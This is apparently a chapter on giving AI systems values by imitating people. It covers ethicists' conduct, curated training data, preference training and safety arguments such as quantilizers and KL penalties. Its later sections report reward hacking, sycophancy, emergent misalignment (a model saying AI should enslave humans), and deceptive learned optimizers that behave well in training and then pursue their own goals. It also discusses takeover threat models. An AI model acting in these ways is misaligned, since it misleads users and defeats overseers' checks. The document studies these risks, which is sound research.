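A developer who doesn't trust admiration as a guide to whom to copy could hire experts. Philosophers who specialize in ethics study moral questions for a living, so their conduct might be a better model than other people's. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) review the published studies that tested this, all of which they led. The studies compared ethicists with other philosophers, and often with professors in other fields, on 18 measures, including voting, answering emails that appeared to come from students, slamming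 doors during talks, and paying the fees for conferences where they spoke.

Fifteen of the 18 measures showed no statistically significant difference. The results of two measures of charity depended on the comparison group, and the remaining measure was unfavorable to ethicists. Among books that were off the shelf in leading academic libraries, 8.5% of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures with equal weight, ethicists fell short of the norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

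Some of these norms are trivial or disputed, and ethicists aren't the only people who borrow ethics books from libraries. Schwitzgebel and Rust also point out that they chose behavior that was easy to count and didn't look at, for instance, whether ethicists speak more gently to their children. The result still counts against using expertise in ethics to identify people who behave well, though it doesn't refute Zagzebski, who would choose people by admiration rather than by job.

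The researchers surveyed about a thousand professors in five American states and got replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The groups' opinions did differ, most of all over charity and eating meat.

| Eating the meat of mammals | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated doing so regularly as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
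| Did so at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported doing so at no meals in a week | 27% | 20% | 14% |

The first two rows don't prove that anyone was inconsistent, since the 37% of ethicists who ate meat could all have been among the 40% who saw nothing wrong with it. The first and third rows are harder to reconcile. If 60% condemn the habit and only 27% abstain, at least 33% of ethicists must condemn it and still eat some meat. The corresponding minimum is 25% for other philosophers and 5% for other professors. (Someone who eats beef once a week may not think of that as "regularly", so the true overlap between condemning the habit and having it could be smaller.)

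The table suggests that a developer's choice of demonstrators matters much more if the system copies their opinions than if it copies what they eat. A system trained on ethicists' meals would order much the same food as one trained on other philosophers' meals, but a system trained on ethicists' judgements would condemn eating meat three times as often as one trained on the judgements of professors outside philosophy.

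The stricter opinions aren't necessarily better ones. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), an earlier account of the survey, describes several possible effects of moral reflection. Reflection might lead people to moral truths without changing how they live. Or it might mainly help them rationalize what they were going to do anyway, in which case ethicists' opinions could be further from the truth than other people's. If the first view is right, copying ethicists' judgments is an excellent plan, since a machine could act on conclusions that ethicists are too weak-willed to follow. The survey fits that view better than the second, because rationalizers' opinions should match their behavior unusually well, and overall the ethicists' didn't. But it can't establish that the ethicists were right about meat.

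The pattern may also vary by country. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes Schönegger and Wagner's repeat of the survey with 417 German-speaking professors. They again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, except that the ethicists condemned eating meat more and reported eating less of it.

### Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

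Michael and Susan Anderson's system, mentioned in the last section, already learned from ethicists' judgments of cases rather than their conduct. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how it learned when a car should take control from its driver. Each option gets a score for each duty, such as staying in lane or respecting the driver's autonomy. If a driver keeps weaving in and out of her lane on an empty road, taking control scores +1 for the lane and −1 for autonomy, and leaving her alone scores the reverse. An ethicist says the car should take control, so the program records that a gain of 2 on the lane outweighed a loss of 2 on autonomy. The program starts with a principle that treats every option as equally good, and adds conditions until the principle agrees with the ethicist on every case.

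The principle derived from six driving cases has five clauses, any one of which is enough to make an option preferable. Under one clause, the option that better keeps the car in its lane is preferable, regardless of anything else. Under another, the option that better prevents harm to people is preferable. If the driver leaves her lane to avoid a child, forcing the car back is preferable under the first clause and leaving the driver alone is preferable under the second, so the principle ranks each option above the other. No ethicist endorsed this result, which comes from generalizing beyond six examples. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle.

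Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by putting 28 questions from four fields, including search and rescue, to five ethicists. The ethicists' answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority matched it on every question. However, 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers always matched the system's. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Anderson and Anderson also hold that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't prevent errors that the ethicists share.

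### Choosing the text

Language models learn from far more text than any group of ethicists could write, so developers who want better examples usually sort what already exists. In a small example of this approach, *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained models on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip that comes with moral labels because Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The best model matched these labels on 90.8% of new sentences, compared with 81.8% for 20 human participants.

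The comic has appeared since 1940, but Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because social conventions had changed so much. They also tested their models on plots from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers, after cutting it from 1,462 plots to 900 to remove racist and misogynistic material. Most people would approve of both choices, but the models had no part in them, and a team using the same method in 1950 would have kept strips that this team left out. For the remaining plots, the researchers asked raters to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in context. That is closer to asking what people usually do than what they should do, so the labels partly brought back existing behavior as the standard, which the selection was meant to improve on.

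A very small set of chosen examples can change how a large model behaves. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI first wrote down how a model ought to respond on sensitive subjects such as injustice, violence and mental health. They then wrote 80 questions with answers that fit these positions, about 120 kilobytes of text, and trained versions of GPT-3 further on them. Human raters judged that these versions kept to the positions better than the original models and better than a control group trained on neutral text of similar quality. An automatic test also found their output less toxic. The effect was greater in larger models. The researchers had chosen the standard before they wrote any examples, drawing on human rights law and Western movements for equality.

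Other teams sort the pretraining text itself. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues trained small models from scratch in several ways, using an automatic scorer to rate the text for toxicity and other faults. One method deleted the low-scoring text. The most successful method kept it and put a tag in front of every passage, marking it as good or bad. After training, the researchers started each output with the "good" tag, and the rate of unwanted content fell by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining. As in the case of the fifth seller, the model has learned to imitate both the liars and the honest sellers, and the tag determines which of them it imitates.

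Tagging has an advantage over deletion when a text both describes a wrong and condemns it. A filter that removed every passage about slavery would also remove abolitionists' pamphlets. Li and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that adding toxic text to a small model's pretraining data gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards.

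Maini and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods in *Safety Pretraining*. They filtered web text, rewrote harmful passages to include an explanation of the harm, added examples of refusals, and tagged what was still harmful. Attempts to get harmful output from the resulting model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model with ordinary pretraining. However, the model was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and refusing dangerous requests is only a small part of good conduct. The filter learned from GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 had itself learned from human raters, so the filter learned people's judgments indirectly.

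Training on text about AI also affects how models behave. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Both effects persisted after post-training, though they were weaker. Most of the misbehavior in the documents was fictional, so a model can evidently imitate what people fear a machine would do, even when people neither act that way nor approve of it.

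### Copying more than the examples

Curation is harder because a model can learn more from an example than the act it contains. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned politics, violence or the place of AI in society. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

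A control experiment helps explain this. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it to teach a security class. Models trained on these examples showed no such change. The assistant wrote the same kind of code in both sets, so the bad code alone can't be the cause. The sets differed in the kind of assistant that would write it, which was treacherous in the original and helpful in the control.

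*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, supports this reading with evidence from inside the model. One internal pattern, which the paper calls a "toxic persona", became more active after such training, and the same pattern responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. A model trained on many novels has learned to write like their villains, and a few thousand treacherous examples seem to be enough to make it do so. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change.

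So a language model infers a trait from a few acts, somewhat as Govindarajulu and colleagues wanted their logical machine to do, but nobody specifies which trait. PALMS benefited from the same tendency, since 80 answers couldn't have covered every sensitive subject. A developer who removes the harmful acts from a record may still leave examples that suggest a servile or evasive character, and the model may generalize from them.

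### From ratings to a trained model

Preference training starts from people's judgments of what a system has written. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) of OpenAI describe the standard procedure in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote model replies for GPT-3 to imitate. The developers then had the system produce several replies to the same request, and the contractors ranked them. From the rankings they trained a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score r. For a pair in which the rater preferred reply A to reply B, its loss is

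$$-\log \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores A one point above B and 1.31 if it scores A one point below B. Finally, the developers adjusted the chatbot by trial and error to produce replies that score well, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the imitator it started as.

Imitation therefore happens in the first step and in the reward model, which imitates the raters' choices. The chatbot doesn't copy what the raters would have written. This matters because people can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't write, and because a rater has nothing to gain from the answer. The seller who hides an accident to make money may well prefer the honest reply when he compares two replies to somebody else's customer.

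Suppose 70% of raters prefer the honest reply and 30% prefer the lie. The reward model's average loss is lowest when it scores the honest reply higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A system that only maximizes the score will be honest every time, although a faithful copy of the sellers would lie to a fifth of its customers. But if 70% of raters prefer a comforting falsehood, the system will tell the falsehood every time. Preference training can therefore follow the majority every time, as always choosing the most likely act does, but the majority is of raters' judgements rather than people's acts.

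Raters share some weaknesses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user's mistaken belief over a correct one. A rater who doesn't know the answer can't reward it reliably, and flattery is pleasant to read. People might not show this fault in their own writing, so training on their judgements instead of their acts can introduce errors as well as remove them.

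### What a dataset of shared values leaves out

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected judgments on a larger scale in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Their ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Paid workers wrote most of the scenarios. In one pair, Eric sees a man running for the elevator and either holds the door or presses the button to close it. The researchers meant the dataset to measure whether models know common moral views, and considered it too small to teach models those views. The best model in 2020 averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder one.

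For the part on well-being, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models with the loss used for reward models, on pairs of events that workers had ranked by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. The learned scores were sensible for many ordinary events and absurd for others. One model scored winning $100,000 higher than winning $101,000. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than being in a severe car accident, an error that no rater made.

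The researchers had several workers relabel each short scenario and discarded those with low agreement. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. This removes careless labels and questions on which decent people differ, but it also treats near-unanimous verdicts as certain. In the slaveholding society where 3% of writers condemn slavery, a post about buying a slave would get about 97% approval and pass the filter. The dataset would record only the majority verdict, whereas behavioral cloning on the same votes would at least have preserved the 3% dissent.

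Hendrycks and colleagues were aware that their labels reflected a particular cultural background. The workers came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and when Indian annotators took the test on everyday morality, they matched the labels 93.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that some of the disagreement reflects real differences between cultures. They also tried to get models to flag contentious cases, using about 1,000 posts that had split the voters. The models did poorly, scoring between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

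### Does the regress defeat the method?

In each of these methods, someone used a standard to decide what the system would imitate, so the system couldn't have learned that standard by imitation. Gabriel predicted this when he asked who the moral expert is and which data to use. The selection can be automatic, as with the toxicity scorers and GPT-4's labels, but the people who train an automatic selector have to choose its examples too, so the selection still depends on a person's judgment.

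Imitation can be a useful way to give machines values even though selecting the right examples requires having some values already, because choosing examples is easier than writing out rules. Parents who can't play the violin can still choose a decent teacher for their child, mostly by listening to how other pupils play. Solaiman and Dennison could recognize and write 80 good answers, but they couldn't have written a rule for every question GPT-3 would ever get. Imitation fills in what the people choosing the examples could never have written down, but it also fills in things they didn't want, as Betley's experiment shows.

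The regress also arises when designers tie a machine to stated principles, because they have to choose the principles and can share a blind spot as easily as raters can. Learning from people therefore doesn't spare engineers from taking a moral position, though the hope that it would was what made bottom-up design attractive. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair process of choosing values, one that people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, instead of trying to identify the true morality first. This gives more people a say in the choice, but it can't guarantee that a mistake they all share will be corrected.

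Selecting the examples also changes what a developer can fairly be accused of under premise 4. The company that trained a system on its raw hiring decisions could say that it had needed data and had never thought about foreign names. Suppose it now deletes every decision in which a manager seems to have rejected an applicant because of a foreign name. It has then judged those rejections to be wrong. It has also read the rejections of people with two-year gaps in their résumés and kept them, so it can no longer say that it never considered them.

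## The case that imitation is the safer choice

If a developer chooses demonstrators badly, the resulting machine will have ordinary human faults. Many defenders of imitation learning accept that risk because they think the alternatives may fail in ways no person ever has.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Both sides call imitation conservative, but in different senses. The safety argument depends only on an imitative system being unlikely to do anything both new and catastrophic. The objection in four premises is that imitation is conservative in the political sense, because it preserves existing practice.

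Suppose B is some disaster. The safety argument needs a ceiling of the form

$$P_{\text{machine}}(B)\le k\cdot P_{\text{people}}(B)$$

where k is a modest number. This limits terrible acts and places no limit on good ones, so a machine that never lies about a car's accidents satisfies it easily. Preserving practice is more demanding, because the machine's behavior would have to match people's in both directions, virtues and vices included. A system could also preserve practice without being safe. If it earned points for keeping a town's customs unchanged, it might lock up anyone who proposed a new one.

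A defender can therefore make the safety argument and still want the hiring managers to stop passing over foreign names. But behavioral cloning prevents disaster only by keeping the machine close to what people do, so it produces both kinds of conservatism together.

Some people would welcome an AI that treats existing human behavior as the standard. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, argued against the French revolutionaries that long-standing customs hold more wisdom than any one person's reasoning, because generations have tried them and dropped what failed. A village might, for example, leave each field unplanted every third year, though nobody wrote down why. An AI trained to maximize this year's harvest would plant every field and exhaust the soil, while one trained to imitate the villagers would keep the custom.

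But the farmers who followed that custom could change it, and they would go hungry if it ruined their soil. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and the people it hurt had no say in whether it continued. The managers don't notice any harm to themselves from their habit, so they have no pressure to drop it. Behavioral cloning also weights acts by how often they appear in the record, not by how long they have survived, so last year's fashion can outweigh a custom five centuries old. Burke gives a reason to hesitate before overriding a custom, but not a reason to copy everything.

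### What can go wrong with a reward

Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't want, as the agent that circled in CoastRunners did. The score leaves out something the designers care about, and a system that searches hard for points finds the gap. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an imaginary system that lowers cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. Making the system more capable doesn't help, because a better search finds more such gaps. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked another company. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

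Inferring the reward from human examples doesn't prevent reward hacking. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) call it common in both this method and ordinary reinforcement learning. Behavioral cloning doesn't score a model on results, so it doesn't reward the model for exploiting flaws in a score. The model may still learn to game targets the way people do. If it were trained on sales staff's emails, it could learn to book next month's orders early to meet a quota, but the training would give it little reason to invent a trick that no salesperson had used.

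Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this contrast to human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then let everyone die. A machine that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They want regulators to restrict long-term planning systems that are trained to be as competent as possible, but not to place the same burden on imitators. Their conclusion covers only extinction and doesn't rule out an imitator doing a great deal of lesser harm.

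### The copycat

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examined the simplest safe imitator in a series of essays. Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would in its place, and nobody has to list the plots it should avoid.

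Christiano first deals with some easier problems. It may be unclear what a person would do "in the AI's situation", but she can operate the machine by remote control, as the dishwasher robot's operator did. If she isn't good enough at the task, she can direct a simpler AI that handles the basic movements, and the new system can then imitate their combined behavior.

His serious worry is that machines and people are good at different things. Suppose a person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If it always knocks them over, it matches the person 5% of the time, whereas if it always stacks them slowly, it never does. The reverse KL divergence from the person is −ln 0.05, or about 3, for constant failure and infinite for slow success,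 so by this measure the best imitation is a robot that fails every time. Forward KL doesn't help with the choice, because the robot can't stack blocks in 3 seconds and the divergence is therefore infinite for everything it can do.

The user wants slow success, which isn't in the record. So the copycat's guarantee fails in practice, and in this case nobody should want it to hold. Christiano concludes that the outcome will depend on how the system approximates a target it can't reach. He considers maximization a sensible fallback. For instance, a rater could score how well an action reproduces the intended behavior, but that brings back a score the system might game.

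In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person could instead perform the task in a way the machine can copy. For example, she could stack the blocks slowly, so that the recorded demonstrations include slow successes. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that something like this tends to happen anyway, because researchers pick tasks their systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways their systems can imitate. Christiano also thought imitation was better suited to powerful reasoners than to weak ones, since only a powerful one can really copy a person. Greater ability should make an imitator more accurate, whereas it helps a system that games its reward find new ways to do so.

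### Picking at random from the best human acts

An exact copy can't do better than the person it copies. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a compromise called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted source of acts, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take each one. It ranks the acts by a score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original weights.

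Let γ(a) be the probability of act a under the trusted source. Discarding everything below the cutoff leaves acts with a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to multiply their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. No act can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If c(a) is the harm that an act does, and is never negative, then the expected harm is

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

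Suppose that a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of making a trade that crashes the market, and that a quantilizer picks from the most profitable 1% of the trades she might make. The quantilizer's chance of causing a crash is at most 100 times hers, or one in 10,000. It is that high only if every crash-causing trade is in the top 1%, and it is zero if none of them is. A maximizer would be certain to crash the market if the most profitable trade were one that caused a crash.

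The designers don't need to know what c is. The bound holds for market crashes and for harms nobody has thought of, provided people rarely cause them. No method with the same guarantee can score higher. To keep every conceivable harm within 1/q times the human level, a system must keep the probability of every act within 1/q times its human probability, and the highest-scoring way to do that is to give the best acts as much probability as the limit allows.

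The quantilizer also separates the two meanings of "conservative". In the earlier example, 80% of car sellers tell the truth. A quantilizer that ranks their answers by honesty, with q at 0.8 or less, always tells the truth, and it makes any rare disaster at most 1/q times as likely as imitation would. It stays within the range of human conduct without reproducing the usual mix of honest and dishonest answers, though someone has to supply the ranking.

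MIRI reports two weaknesses that Taylor identified in quantilizers. First, they do badly when they make repeated decisions. If a system applies q = 0.1 separately to three decisions, a harm that requires one specific sequence of three acts can become 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted source. Applying q once to the whole sequence limits the increase to a factor of 10, but the system then gains less from each choice. Second, quantilizers do badly when ordinary acts tend to be very good or very bad. An emergency surgeon's decisions may save many patients and kill a few, which is acceptable on balance. If the scoring is poor, a quantilizer could keep the fatal decisions and discard the ones that made up for them.

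*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, a program that has learned to produce examples like those in its training data. For example, a language model might produce replies on the condition that they score in the top 1%. The trusted source is then the model's estimate of people, which can be wrong. If people cause a disaster once in a million tries but the model's estimate is one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it up to one time in ten.

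### An imitator that asks for help

Predictions of what people would do are least reliable in situations missing from the record. Some imitators return control to a person in those situations, including two that Brown and colleagues mention, SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, which do so when they predict that their action would differ a lot from the demonstrator's. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) tried to prove what such a system can guarantee. Earlier proofs about compounding error assumed that the environment resets, so that a driver, for example, would get a new car after every crash. Their proof doesn't need that assumption, and it applies from the machine's first action.

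Their imitator begins with a large collection of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a starting weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the models that gave her act a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The imitator shortlists the heaviest models, and a number called α determines how far down the ranking the list goes. It then assigns each possible act the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it. If the models all give the same probabilities, these minimums add up to 1 and the imitator acts alone. If the models differ, the minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

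Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop suiting them. After 1,000 steps, the shortlisted models' estimates of the chance that the agent would pick one combination of features for one of the clients ranged from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run. Clients make requests on only three steps in eight, so it asked for help on about 4% of requests.

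As long as the correct model of the demonstrator is on the shortlist, the imitator acting alone never gives an act a higher probability than the demonstrator would, because it always uses the lowest estimate. The chance that the correct model ever drops off the shortlist is at most α/w, where w is that model's starting weight. In the travel example, this limit is about five in a billion if all half a million models start with equal weight. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time, and that an event's probability under the imitator approaches zero as its probability under the demonstrator does.

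The last guarantee is very weak. The ceiling on the imitator's chance of causing a disaster falls only with the cube of roughly the number of zeros in the demonstrator's chance of causing it. With the numbers from the travel example, the ceiling is above 100%, and so sets no limit, unless her chance is below one in a number more than 20 quintillion digits long. The simulation results were far better than the proof guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof exists.

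They also assume that the collection includes an exact model of the demonstrator, which they concede is often unrealistic. Someone has to guess w to choose α. The guarantee about disasters also requires the world to respond to an act in the same way whether the machine or the person chose it, but people try to trick chatbots in ways they wouldn't try with a travel agent. Even if every assumption holds, the machine is only as safe as the demonstrator, and it leaves the hard cases to her.

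### Are people safe?

The engineer Wei Dai has argued that people have safety problems too. Our moral habits formed in a narrow range of circumstances, and we may behave badly in very different ones or when we gain great power. A copy of a decent clerk might behave badly if it ran a ministry and worked a thousand times faster than she does.

This exposes a weakness in Cohen and Hutter's argument. If no one has ever controlled all of humanity, the record also has no example of how a person would behave with that much power. Many people who had nearly unlimited power over one country were murderous. Cohen and Hutter could answer that a copy of a clerk wouldn't get that far on its own, since clerks don't know how to take over the world. That is fair, but people might hand it the power because it is cheap and tireless. The safety argument therefore works best for machines that do existing human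 jobs and have about as much power as the people in those jobs. This excludes some of the work companies most want AI to do.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his colleagues warned in 2025 that models trained to imitate people may copy human deception and self-preservation. Both are common in human writing. A model told that its developer is about to shut it down has few close precedents to imitate. The nearest are people facing death or dismissal and robots in novels, and almost all of them resist.

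A defender can reply that human deception is mostly limited, as it was in the die-roll experiments, and that developers can filter or tag the dishonest examples. But developers rely partly on a system's own answers to find out what is wrong with it, so a modest amount of lying does more damage there than in games of chance. A system that lies in one safety check in five may hide the fault that the check was meant to find.

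### When rare acts add up

If people in some job do something seriously wrong once in 10,000 decisions, a system that copies them exactly will do about 1,000 seriously wrong things in ten million decisions. Similarly, if one human trade in a million causes a crash, ten million human trades would cause about ten crashes. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01 making the same number of trades, the upper bound is 1,000 crashes.

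A human workforce making the same ten million decisions would also do about 1,000 wrong things, so a defender can say that the machine has added no errors. This is a good answer if the machine only replaces people, but it is weaker if lower costs lead to far more decisions or if the errors come in clusters. Errors can cluster because copies of a system share the same weaknesses, so a swindler who finds one can exploit it in every copy, whereas human clerks have different weaknesses. Having the system always take its most likely action, instead of sampling, would help only with faults that are rare in every situation.

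For a disaster that needs to happen only once, the number of chances matters more than the rate. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of happening is almost certain to happen at least once in ten million independent tries. But people make far more than ten million decisions a day and civilization is still here, presumably because one person can cause few disasters large enough to end it. An exact copy of a person, with no more knowledge or access than that person has, would face the same obstacles.

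### Predicting people without being like them

Training a model to imitate people doesn't require it to resemble a person inside, since the loss depends only on the probabilities it outputs. Predicting a piece of writing can also take more skill than producing it. A chemist can read a boiling point off a thermometer, but a model predicting the chemist's report has to get the number from its training or calculate it.

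In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, one character objects to the idea of making AI safe by imitation by comparing language models to an alien actress. An actress can play a drunk convincingly without being drunk, and she has plans for after the show. The other character doesn't find this compelling. Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that advanced imitators could be deadly. In most of these arguments, some part of the machine takes over its behavior for purposes of its own.

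In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that to predict very well, a system must decide what to think about, and that the part making those decisions would have the goal of accurate prediction, which it could best achieve by taking control of humanity's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation inside a computer. The simplest explanation of its experience is therefore that its choices have no effects outside the computer, and an agent that believes this has no reason to try to control anything there.

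In 2023 he argued that a system able to simulate a person doing mathematics, or reasoning from ends to means, must contain those abilities somewhere. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but reply that the planning needed to predict people is human planning, which they describe as a bit lazy, and that producing a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. To predict what a manager will write next, a system might work out which emails and bank transfers would get a computer factory built. But no money moves unless someone gives the system access to the account. This second reply was stronger when language models only wrote text. Developers now routinely give them tools for sending email and running programs, so they often have the means to act on a plan. That doesn't affect the first reply, that the plan would be a human one.

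David Krueger argues that "achieve X" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner might adopt the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to account for the whole record of human behavior, and nobody in it ever took over the world to make sure of finishing a task. This seems right for a predictor that has learned well. The case they find hardest to settle comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, although that paper discusses reinforcement learners. In the version for imitators, part of the network has its own goal. It imitates people faithfully during training so that training will leave it unchanged, then pursues that goal once the network is in use.

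Cohen and Hutter say that during training, a part that pursues goals would only have to approve what the imitating part produces, which a rock could do just as well. Each training step would therefore tend to remove the useless part and put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and is more complicated if the two parts share parameters. It also concerns a system that developers train only to predict. If developers later reward the system for results, the part that pursues goals is no longer useless, and training would tend to keep it.

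### Penalties for straying from the imitator

Developers who want both reward and safety often combine them. They train a system to earn reward r, but subtract a penalty for departing from a trusted policy π₀, usually a language model that has learned to imitate people:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the reverse KL divergence from π₀, so it falls mainly on acts to which π₀ assigns almost no probability. Its effect resembles that of a quantilizer. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer has a reverse KL divergence of exactly ln 100, or about 4.6, from its trusted source, if no acts tie at the cutoff.

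A KL limit protects much less against rare disasters, however, because it restrains the average departure from the trusted policy, not the largest one. If the trusted policy performs an act once in a million times, the quantilizer performs it at most 0.01% of the time. A policy restrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 could perform it 38% of the time and otherwise behave like the trusted policy. It would do so only if the reward for the act were very large, but reward hacking usually involves a large reward for a bizarre act.

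*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further problem. In practice π₀ is only a prediction of the trusted person, and a good predictor stays uncertain about situations it hasn't seen. Suppose she would never do a certain thing, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in 1,000. If the penalty were measured against the person herself, it would be infinite for an agent that did this. Measured against the predictor, the penalty for doing it every time is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which a large enough reward will outweigh. A capable agent even has a reason to seek out unfamiliar situations, because the predictor's uncertainty makes the penalty smaller there. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the KL constraint is no longer reliable when the base policy is a predictor of this kind.

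Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the new rule, which comes from the imitator that asks for help, the system doesn't perform an act by itself if any credible model of the person assigns that act zero probability. According to a summary of their work, the method is so far computationally intractable, and developers would have to approximate it. The proof wouldn't automatically apply to an approximation, and even for the original method it guarantees little about rare disasters.

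### Systems that imitate only in part

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, called imitation a dominant way of training machines, though few researchers thought of their work that way. Translation programs copied human translators, and object-recognition programs copied the people who labeled the pictures. The argument that imitation is safer would have applied to much of the AI of that time, although those systems were too limited to cause much worry.

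By 2025, Cohen and colleagues were describing all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. So for the agents of 2026, the argument applies most directly to the first stage of training, which produces a base model that few customers use. The finished agent still gets much of its knowledge and many of its habits from human text, which may well make most of its behavior more familiar and easier to predict. But developers have also trained it to succeed at tasks, so the fact that no person would do something doesn't show that the agent won't.

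How much of imitation's safety survives later training depends on how intensive that training is and what it rewards. A few hundred examples that teach a model to answer politely leave it close to the base model. Long training on tasks where only the result counts gives it the incentive that pure imitators lack. Under Cohen and Hutter's advice, regulators would presumably restrict an agent that developers had trained to be as competent as possible at long projects, however much human writing it had learned from first.

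## Whether an imitator can judge better than the people it copies

Defenders of imitation also reply that a learner may surpass its teachers, like Turing's pupil. If a machine could do this in morals, premise 3 would be too strong, because the machine would drop some of its demonstrators' errors without anyone correcting them. Programs have already outdone the people they learned from at sorting patients, rating students and playing chess. How far this carries over to moral judgment depends on what kind of mistakes people make.

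### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose the right fine for some offense is $100. A court's judges set fines that average $120, and a single judge's fine typically lands about $50 above or below that average. The scatter is random error, which arises because one judge is tired and another has just heard a worse case. The extra $20 is systematic error, because all the judges share it. If b is the shared error, σ the typical scatter and n the number of judges whose fines we average, and if their scatter is independent, the average fine has an expected squared error of

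$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With one judge this comes to 400 + 2,500, a typical miss of about $54, and with 25 judges it comes to 400 + 100, a typical miss of about $22. Adding judges reduces only the second term, so the typical miss can't fall below $20.

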